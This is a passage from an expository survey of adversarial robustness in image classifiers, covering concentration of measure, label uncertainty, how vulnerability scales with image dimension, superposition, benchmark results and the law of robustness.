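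On MNIST, the best half-space only grew from 1.25% to 1.75%, so the network that had seemed close to the limit was far from it. On CIFAR-10, the region grew from 5.22% to 6.28% with changes of up to 8 levels, and from 5.19% to 7.34% with changes of up to 16. If the images had a Gaussian spread along the chosen direction, it would take changes of about 140 to 150 levels to bring half of them into the region. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of fragility in these collections.

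They found an error region with an adversarial risk of only 6.28% on CIFAR-10 at that error rate and distance, so, apart from sampling error, no inequality that holds for every error region can force a higher risk. But they did not build a classifier that errs only in this region, and such a classifier would be unusual. For example, a half-space with most of its weight on a few neighbouring pixels might contain the pictures that are brightest in one corner, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to misclassify exactly those pictures.

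### Errors that networks actually make

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates this problem with two equally common Gaussian classes. A point's true label depends on which side of the plane midway between the class means it lies. For a small error rate, the region that expands least is a half-space at the end of one class farthest from the other, where points are easiest to classify. A real classifier is more likely to err near the midway plane, where the data may be denser and the error region expands faster.

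To exclude such unrealistic regions, they measure how much people disagree about an image. Let η_y(x) be the share of people who give image x the label y, and let c be its official label. The label uncertainty of x is

$$u(x) = 1 - \eta_c(x) + \max_{y \ne c} \eta_y(x).$$

An image's label uncertainty is 0 if everyone chooses the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label. If 70% of people see a cat, 20% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.5. Earlier researchers had collected many people's labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average uncertainty of these images is below 0.1, as is the uncertainty of more than 80% of them. For the images that the leading robust networks got wrong, the average was between 0.17 and 0.23.

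Zhang and Evans then repeated the search, allowing only regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. The table compares all three estimates for ℓ∞ changes with trained networks. The networks date from 2018, except in the last row, which uses the best network available to Zhang and Evans.

| Images and largest change | Region searched | Share of images in region | Share after expansion | Network's failures without and with attack |
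|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Outside boxes | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Half-space | 1.25% | 1.75% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Outside boxes | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Half-space | 5.22% | 6.28% | 12.70%, 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | High label uncertainty | about 8% | about 18% | about 8%, 34% |

In the last row, the network failed on 34% of images under attack, including about 8% that it got wrong without an attack. The estimated minimum at this error rate was about 10% without the uncertainty condition, so concentration alone accounts for about 2 percentage points. Requiring uncertain errors raises the minimum to 18%, adding another 8 points, and the remaining 16 are unexplained. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may be a more fundamental cause of fragility than concentration. But the 18% is again an upper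 estimate, from a search over boxes on only a few thousand images, so some of the 8 points may come from an imperfect search.

They also tested letting a network decline to answer. Removing the most uncertain 2% of test images raised one network's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. Under attack, the network had failed on roughly 170 of the 200 removed images, but it had failed on about 4,000 of the full 10,000.

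### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, conclude that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localised. A class is localised if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and has a volume of at most Ce^(−εd). They call this property "concentration", but it is very different from concentration of measure. For example, the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional ball has concentration of measure but is not localised in a much smaller part of the ball.

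Suppose that all inputs lie in the unit ball, and that moving a data point by ε never takes it outside the ball. Suppose also that a classifier has a robust risk of at most δ, meaning that at most a fraction δ of inputs lie within ε of a point that the classifier assigns to a class other than the input's own. By the theorem, at least one class is then localised, with C equal to the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, every class is localised, with δ replaced by Kδ and C equal to the largest of these volumes.

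For the proof, note that the robust risk is an average over the classes, so it is at most δ for some class k. Let A be the region with label k, and let A₋ be the points of A whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely in A. At least 1 − δ of class k is in A₋. Expanding A₋ by ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on the volume of such expansions, then gives

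$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/d} \ge \mathrm{Vol}(A_-)^{1/d} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/d},$$

where B is the unit ball. Since B is at least as large as A,

$$\mathrm{Vol}(A_-) \le (1-\varepsilon)^d\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-\varepsilon d}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

The theorem's assumption about the edge of the ball already implies most of its conclusion. If no change of length ε can leave the unit ball, all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has at most e^(−εd) of the unit ball's volume. Every class is therefore localised whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem only reduces C from the volume of the whole ball to that of one label's region.

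Shafahi and colleagues' earlier proof for the cube gives a necessary condition for robustness without this assumption. If a label covers at most half of the unit cube, the inputs with that label that are more than ε from every other label fill at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. A classifier can be robust on a class only if nearly all of the class lies among those inputs. They fill at most 0.7% of the cube at ε = 1, and less than one part in 10 trillion at ε = 3. A class must therefore be localised for a classifier to be robust on it at these distances, at least if its label covers at most half of the cube.

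### Separated classes

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of class k's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, there is a classifier with robust risk of at most δ + γ.

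The classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, unless the point is also within ε of another class's set. The remaining points can have any label. If a member x of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from all the other sets, then after a change of length at most ε it is still within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label is still k. Only members outside S_k, at most δ of the class, and members within 2ε of another set, at most γ, can fail.

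Volume matters indirectly, although neither the condition nor the proof uses it. In a high-dimensional cube or sphere, almost every point is close to any set that takes up a noticeable share of the volume, so if the classes are far apart, at most one of them can take up such a share.

One of the paper's examples has two classes on the unit sphere. The small class lies within 0.1 radians of a pole, with every angle up to 0.1 equally likely, and the large class is uniform on the rest of the sphere. If the classes are equally common and the boundary is at the edge of the small class, changes of 0.01 radians can fool the classifier on about 5% of inputs. Moving the boundary to 0.8 radians from the pole makes the classifier much more robust. At d = 100, it then mislabels fewer than one in a trillion members of the large class, and a change of 0.5 radians can fool it on no member of the small class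 and on less than 1% of the large one. The large class is highly concentrated, but this does no harm because the classifier's error rate is so small.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) had already measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest image of a different class in four image collections. If all members of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class still classifies every input correctly after any change smaller than r, because the changed input is less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other. The last column of the table gives this r.

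| Collection | Usual limit on changes | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few such images. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger still. Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on these datasets, unlike in the example of a thousand weak features, where the classes overlap.

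However, these distances are between samples, and samples in high dimensions are far apart almost regardless of their labels. If 50,000 points are drawn uniformly from the unit cube with d = 3,072 and labeled by coin flips, then with probability above 99.99%, every two of them differ by more than 0.9 in some coordinate. The classes are then more than four times as far apart as in CIFAR-10, yet no classifier can be right about more than half of new points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee accuracy or robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, but the coin-flip example shows that this is weak evidence. People agree almost unanimously on the labels of most CIFAR-10 images, which is better evidence that the classes are distinct, although it doesn't measure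 the distance between them.

### Human vision as an existence proof

People recognise photographs despite small changes, which suggests that a robust classifier for natural images exists. Pal and colleagues make this argument, as does *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). Human robustness also counts against concentration. People sometimes misread digits, for example by taking a badly written 5 for a 6. If digits formed a concentrated space, a small change to almost any digit could turn it into one that a person with even a 1% error rate would misread. But Pal and colleagues point out that people seem very robust to small ℓ2 changes.

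The argument has two weaknesses. First, people supply the labels that count as true, so individual viewers can be wrong by this standard but human judgement as a whole can't. Second, nobody has attacked a person the way researchers attack a network, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement. As the previous section showed, a classifier can withstand large random changes and still fail after a small chosen one. Changes designed to fool a network are a better test of people than random changes, but they may still be far from the worst changes for a human viewer.

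There is also some direct evidence that human vision is not perfectly robust. Pal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, in which adversarial images fooled people who had limited time to look at them. This is a weaker failure than a network's, since a viewer can normally look again, but it suggests that human vision is only approximately a robust classifier.

Even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes a family of data distributions in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the label. A learning algorithm can find a linear classifier that is perfectly accurate on new data, and a perfectly robust classifier exists for every distribution in the family. The paper shows that these two facts do not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned.

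### What each side would have to show

Bastounis and colleagues hold that current theory gives a "plausible high-level explanation" for the fragility of image classifiers, but acknowledge a gap between the theorems and practice. They expect later theorems to use assumptions that are more realistic and easier to check, perhaps based on separability dimension. Zhao (2026) is more cautious in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Zhao accepts that high-dimensional geometry can put a small error region close to many inputs, but adds that the geometry of real data and the choice of a meaningful distance complicate this explanation.

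The two positions are partly compatible, because the survey's explanation is broader than concentration of the data. For example, random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which explains why chosen changes work so much better than random ones, whether or not photographs form a concentrated space. The estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are evidence only against the stronger claim that the distribution of images makes fragility unavoidable.

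Defending that stronger claim would require a lower bound on expansion for the error regions that training produces. A bound for all regions can't be enough, given the half-spaces that Prescott and colleagues found. The bound would also have to predict roughly how large a change fools a given network. Zhang and Evans's condition on uncertain labels is a step toward such a bound, but it leaves almost half of their network's failures unexplained.

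Sceptics would need to train a classifier whose robustness comes close to what the estimates allow, or identify another cause that predicts the failures. Yang and colleagues propose overfitting as a possible cause. The three most robust training methods they tested did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for two of them.

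Low concentration would not make a network safe, because an attacker can also use inputs outside the region where real data lie. The estimates cover only images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation at several larger sizes, as the next section describes.

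## How vulnerability changes with dimension in trained networks

Several research groups have found that networks trained on larger images can be fooled by smaller changes to each pixel, but they give different reasons for it. Part of the disagreement is about measurement. If the shortest successful change has the same Euclidean length at every image size, its root-mean-square size per coordinate falls like 1/√d, because the same length is spread over d coordinates. A network can therefore look more fragile at larger image sizes when the change is measured per coordinate, but no more fragile when it is measured by Euclidean length.

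### Weights and the number of inputs

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in the classifier instead of the data. Their simplest case is a single neuron computing a weighted sum w·x of d inputs. Engineers usually start training with random weights of mean 0 and variance 1/d, so that the output varies about as much as a single input does. The average absolute weight is then about 0.8/√d. An attacker who can change every input by ε can move the output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.8ε√d. With ε = 0.01, the output can move by 0.44 at d = 3,072 and by 3.1 at d = 150,528. For comparison, the output's standard deviation is about 1 if the inputs have variance 1.

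Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d, because they did not account for weights getting smaller as their number grows. The Euclidean length of w is about 1 for any d, so a change of fixed Euclidean length has the same maximum effect in every dimension. As with the linear classifier in the first section, the factor of √d appears only when the limit is on the change per pixel.

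Counting paths extends the result to deep networks. The slope of the output with respect to one input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. ReLU layers set about half of all signals to zero, so engineers double the initial variance to 2/n for a neuron with n inputs. If the layers have n₁, n₂, … inputs per neuron, the squared contribution of a path averages 1/(n₁n₂…), up to a constant. There are n₁n₂… paths into the output, so the squares add up to a constant, whatever the width or depth of the network. The theorem covers convolutional networks but not networks with shortcuts that skip layers, and it holds only at the start of training.

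Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained networks with the same number of parameters at every size, using various strengths of adversarial training. With ordinary training, the sum of the absolute slopes still grew in proportion to √d, and so did the damage from small attacks. Accuracy on unattacked images was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, and this accuracy began to fall only when the growth had almost disappeared.

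They also found that slopes were much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap again grew like √d. They suggest that networks may revert to something like their initial state away from the training data.

### Enlarging the same picture

Copying pixels adds no information, so enlarging images this way tests the effect of dimension alone. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging each side of every image by a factor of b multiplies the best achievable Euclidean robustness by b, so the best robustness per pixel doesn't change. They also trained classifiers on MNIST digits with 28, 56 and 112 pixels per side. After ordinary training, classifiers of enlarged digits were far easier to fool. After adversarial training, each doubling of the side doubled the distance needed to fool the classifier, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. The extra fragility therefore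 came from ordinary training, not from the geometry of the larger space.

If the first layer connects every neuron to every pixel, this happens because of how training updates that layer's weights. Each step of ordinary training adds multiples of training images to a neuron's weights. Enlarged images are constant within each block of copied pixels, so each step changes all the weights in a block by the same amount. The random initial differences between those weights therefore remain, unless the training method also shrinks all weights towards zero. These differences have no effect on unaltered enlarged images, where only a block's total weight matters, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the pixels of a block separately. Adversarial training can remove the differences because it uses images whose pixels vary within blocks. This explanation holds only roughly for convolutional networks,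 which apply the same weights at many positions.

Shafahi and colleagues suspected that their adversarially trained digit classifiers were close to the fundamental limit. The low estimates of concentration for MNIST in the previous section make this unlikely.

In another test, Shafahi and colleagues held dimension almost fixed by comparing digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both collections have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs, which they think lowers the limit on robustness for every classifier. But the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that training simply does worse on harder images.

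Extra pixels in real photographs do carry information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues collected about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, at 256 by 256 pixels, and made smaller versions of them. Vulnerability rose with image size much as before, but adversarially trained networks combined accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the smaller versions.

### Real pictures at four sizes

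Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues carried out a much larger study of this kind in 2026, with three collections of pictures:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to say which of ten image generators made each one.

They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so d ranges from 12,288 to 480,000. At each size they trained each of four architectures in four ways: with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoiser. They trained 192 networks in all.

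Before attacking the networks, they measured how little of the unit cube each class fills. For each class they took the smallest box that contains all its images and has its sides along the principal directions. They then computed the exponent

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{d},$$

so the box has volume e^(−λd), and its sides have a geometric mean of e^(−λ). Such a box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. They therefore used smaller pictures, of 32 to 96 pixels per side, and expanded each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, rotations, crops and similar alterations.

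The average exponent for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the mean side of the box fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The exponent rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. Some of this rise may come from the method. At 96 pixels, VegSeed has only slightly more images than dimensions (27,648), which makes the narrowest sides of the box come out too short. A rough calculation for independent Gaussian samples suggests that this adds about 0.4 to the exponent, out of VegSeed's total rise of 2.1. The true effect could be larger, because VegSeed's images are altered copies of the same 300 photographs and so are far from independent.

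Even much smaller exponents would leave the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues with nothing to say about these classes. The theorem depends on the maximum density U_c of a class. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λd) must have a density of at least e^(λd) somewhere. With a mean squared change per coordinate of γ, the guaranteed probability of failure is then at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}}\,e^{-d(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}.$$

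This is useful only if πγ is at least about as large as λ. For λ = 0.80, γ has to be about 0.25, which is a root-mean-square change of half the brightness range. For λ = 2.91, the change has to be 96% of the range. The attacks in the study succeeded with γ below 0.001 on every network, and sometimes below 10⁻⁷, so the theorem doesn't explain why these networks are fragile. High exponents don't guarantee that the networks are robust either, because localisation is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

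Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked each network by following the gradient in small steps until the label changed, tuning the steps to keep the change to the image small. They recorded the mean squared error, γ, that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This error fell at every increase in image size for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence on Food-30, and in 46 of 48 cases on ResynthDB. The table converts some of the errors into total Euclidean distance, √(dγ). "Most robust" means the best network at each size, which is not always the same one.

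| Images and network | Error at 64 pixels | Error at 400 pixels | Distance at 64 pixels | Distance at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, most robust | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| VegSeed, undefended CLIP | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResynthDB, undefended ResNet50 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

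As image width grows from 64 to 400 pixels, d grows 39-fold. If the total distance stayed the same, as the weight-scaling argument predicts, the error would fall 39-fold. If robustness per pixel stayed the same, as it does for the best classifiers of enlarged images, the distance would grow 6.25-fold. The first four rows lie between these two cases, so the attacker needed a larger total change to fool the network on larger pictures, but a smaller change per pixel.

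In the last row the total distance fell by almost half, so spreading a fixed length over more pixels can't fully explain that result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when the task depends on weak cues. The traces an image generator leaves are probably faint, and large pictures preserve more of them.

The undefended CLIP model's distance doubled while its error fell tenfold, but the number of weights per neuron can't explain this trend. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of it. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so it had 150,528 inputs throughout. Between picture widths of 256 and 400 pixels, both of which CLIP shrinks to 224, the total distance barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.29. The error halved over that range mainly because it is an average over 2.4 times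 as many values.

Some of these changes are also too small to matter for ordinary image files. An error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ is a root-mean-square change of about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. If an attacker spread it evenly over the picture, rounding to whole levels when the file is saved would erase it. A practical attack with the same error would have to make larger changes to fewer pixels, or feed unrounded values to the network.

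Higher resolution can also reduce total errors under a very weak attack, because networks trained on larger pictures were more accurate without an attack.

### Choosing the wrong label

An attacker may want one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. If every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, steering the input towards a chosen label adds at most about

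$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

to the distance in the bound. With ten labels of equal volume this is 0.86, and with a thousand it is 1.5. For a fixed error per pixel, the total distance grows like √d, so the addition becomes negligible. The proof still needs classes with bounded density, which the measured exponents rule out for these pictures.

On the most robust networks in the experiments, targeting an average label raised the mean squared error of the change by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9, making the change 1.5 to 2 times as long. The hardest label required a change up to 2.5 times as long. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, the error factor for an average label fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5, then rose to 3.9. Controlling the label took little extra change at every size, but the evidence that the relative increase shrinks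 as d grows is mixed.

### What a network confidently calls a cat

The studies so far start from an image and look for the nearest one on which the network fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead study the set of all images to which a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they generate an image of uniform random noise and change it step by step in the direction that most raises the network's confidence in, say, "cat". After each step, they set any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They stop when the confidence passes 90%.

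They collected up to a million such samples for a class and estimated their dimension with the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbours method. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the two-nearest-neighbours estimate was at least 500. For real photographs of one class, the figures were about 10 and 20 respectively. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

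Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the set of images a network calls a cat is exponentially larger than the set a person would. In their view this explains adversarial examples, because a set that fills so much of image space must come close to every image. They illustrate the idea with a solid ellipsoid of dimension m placed at random in the unit cube. If R is the root-mean-square of its radii, the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid averages about

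$$\frac{d-m}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{m}{6}} - R\right)^2.$$

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random points differ by 1/6 per coordinate in mean square, and the ellipsoid can't reduce that difference in the d − m missing directions. The second term is the distance left within the ellipsoid's own directions. At d = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low m to about 50 at full dimension, with radii spread evenly between 6 and 30. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and gives 11 at full dimension. A more exact calculation agrees with 50.)

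How far the distance falls depends on the radii as much as on the dimension. With R = 1, a full-dimensional ellipsoid still has a squared distance of about 470. A tiny ball is also full-dimensional, but almost nothing lies close to it. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone can't determine the distance.

To test the idea, the researchers compared 18 published CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower estimated dimensions, although nobody had trained them to reduce it. The squared distance from the noise to the region also increased, from close to zero for the networks with the highest dimension to about 600 for those with the lowest. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, and most of their samples still looked like noise. A few classes in these networks had ratios of about 80 to 140, and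 some of their samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. The researchers found similar trends on ImageNet.

### Does starting from noise inflate the dimension?

A million samples of pure uniform noise with d = 3,072 would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. This is probably because a very small change is enough to make the network classify noise as a cat, so the samples are still almost entirely noise and have the dimension of noise. At d = 150,528, a million samples of pure noise would give about 131,000, again close to the figure for the ordinary ImageNet network.

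Starting from photographs would presumably give a very different estimate. An ordinary network's label for a photograph also changes after a tiny step, so the samples would be nearly unaltered photographs, with a participation ratio of around 10 for the same network and class. A network's confidence varies continuously with the image, so an image above 90% confidence stays above it after any small enough change in any direction. The region is therefore full-dimensional for all 18 networks, and the estimates describe how the samples spread inside it rather than its dimension.

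As a check, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the class "truck", starting from photographs instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely related to them across networks. This supports their use of noise to measure distance, but they did not report the dimension of the samples found from photographs. They also gave CLIP a prompt of random letters and got about the same dimension as for "a photo of a bedroom", so the high dimension does not depend on the prompt's meaning, as we would expect if it came from the noise. When they varied the number of samples on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off by a million samples. The two-neighbour estimate kept rising, but the order of the networks stayed the same.

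The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. Reaching the threshold on a robust network therefore requires images more extreme than most real cat photographs, which lengthens the path from noise and may lower the measured dimension.

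The networks still differ in that an ordinary one will confidently give any label to an image that is almost pure noise, while a robust one will not. The correlation with robust accuracy suggests that networks that resist attacks on photographs also tend to resist attacks on noise. It doesn't show that high dimension causes the failures, since both measurements could result from how steeply the network's confidence changes.

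### Features that share neurons

A rival account attributes adversarial vulnerability to the network itself. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that networks represent features of an image as directions in the space of neuron outputs. This space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than there are neurons. If few features are present at a time, the network can use these extra directions to represent more features than it has neurons, with slight interference between them, which is called superposition.

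An attacker can make the interference add up. Let εᵢ be the overlap between a target feature and feature i, and suppose the attacker changes feature i by δᵢ. The target then shifts by Σδᵢεᵢ. For changes of total Euclidean length η, the largest possible shift is η√(Σεᵢ²). If there are k other features in random directions, each εᵢ² averages 1/n, so the largest shift is about

$$\eta\sqrt{k/n}.$$

With 100 features and 20 neurons, a worst-case change shifts the target by 2.2η, while a change in a random direction typically shifts it by only 0.22η. On this account, vulnerability depends on the number of features per neuron, so adding pixels matters only if it leads the network to learn more features than it has neurons.

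Gorton and Lewis studied superposition in small models that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the models used more superposition and were more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference. Some adversarially trained models were more robust than their superposition alone would suggest, so the arrangement of the features also matters.

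The evidence for real networks is indirect because nobody can yet control how much superposition they contain. The researchers fitted sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few learned features, to ResNet18 networks trained to different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately in the more robust networks. In the last group of layers, strong attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

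Gorton and Lewis take better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition, and write that they know of no other explanation. The earlier example of a thousand weak features suggests another possible explanation. Adversarial training made the classifier in that example ignore the weak features, and a network that has dropped many features leaves less to reconstruct, however much the remaining ones overlap. The example also shows that superposition isn't necessary for fragility, because the classifier has a single output and no shared neurons but is still fragile. The experiments support only the claim that superposition could be a major cause of fragility in large networks.

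### Robust accuracy on standard benchmarks

*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* reported that the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on the public leaderboard RobustBench was 65.87% in late 2020, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The undefended network on the leaderboard scored 0%. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, so that results are comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the best results as of July 2026.

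| Images | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in Euclidean length | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four come from MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network's internal signals after training, and the leaderboard had no newer entries. Robust networks still lose a lot of ordinary accuracy. The best undefended networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91% on ImageNet, though some of their advantage comes from better architectures. When Bunzel compared 184 of the leaderboard's 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points (CIFAR-10, Euclidean changes) to 17.5 (CIFAR-100).

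In these results, robust accuracy doesn't track the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and the same limit on changes per pixel, but robust accuracy differs by 30 points, presumably because a hundred classes are harder to tell apart than ten. ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels have 49 times as many coordinates, yet the best network has higher robust accuracy on them than on CIFAR-100. ImageNet's limit per pixel is half as large, but it allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 6.1, compared with 1.7 for the CIFAR images.

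## What a robust network requires: size, data and verification

The estimates for small photographs do not rule out classifiers much more robust than any that exist. Building one may require more parameters or more training examples than researchers have used so far. Even with plenty of both, training may produce a fragile network, and it may be impossible to distinguish that network from a robust one by testing it on data.

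### The law of robustness

A model with about as many parameters as data points can usually fit the data exactly, much as N unknowns are usually enough to solve N equations. Neural networks often have far more parameters than that. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, for a wide range of models and data, fitting noisy data smoothly requires the extra parameters.

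Let the inputs have a typical length of about 1, and let the labels y lie between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known, so no function can have a smaller expected squared error on new data. A model whose average squared error on N training points is only σ² − κ, for some κ > 0, has therefore memorised part of the noise. With high probability, every model f with P parameters that does this has a Lipschitz constant of at least

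$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{P}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Keeping the Lipschitz constant fixed as the data grow thus takes on the order of Nd parameters instead of N. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, Nd is 154 million.

### One function, then all of them

The data must satisfy isoperimetry in its functional form. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L,

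$$\Pr(|f(X) - \mathbb{E}f(X)| \ge t) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

where Pr stands for probability, since P now counts parameters. A Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate satisfies this with c = 1.

In the simplest case, the labels are pure noise. Half of the N points are labelled +1 and half −1, regardless of the inputs, and f has to match every label. Fix f before drawing the Gaussian inputs. If the median of f is at most 0, each point labelled +1 needs a value at least 1 above the median, which has probability at most e^(−d/(2L²)). If the median is above 0, the same argument applies to the points labelled −1. Either way, this has to happen at N/2 points, so f fits all the data with probability at most e^(−Nd/(4L²)).

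Now count the functions. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, an architecture with P parameters can represent at most 2^(32P) functions. The chance that at least one of them fits with a constant of at most L is therefore at most

$$2^{32P}\, e^{-Nd/(4L^2)}.$$

A network with Lipschitz constant at most L is very unlikely to fit N training examples in d dimensions unless it has at least about Nd/(89L²) parameters. For N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that is 430,000 parameters if L = 2 and 17,000 if L = 10. If L is unlimited, counting bits gives a minimum of only about 1,600.

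Bubeck and Sellke allow real-valued parameters, so they replace the list of functions with a finite grid that has a point close to every function in the class. If the parameters are not enormous, the logarithm of the grid's size is P times a logarithmic factor.

They also allow an approximate fit. Write g(x) for the average label at x and z = y − g(x) for the noise. Averaged over the training points,

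$$\overline{(f-y)^2} = \overline{z^2} + 2\,\overline{z(g-f)} + \overline{(g-f)^2}.$$

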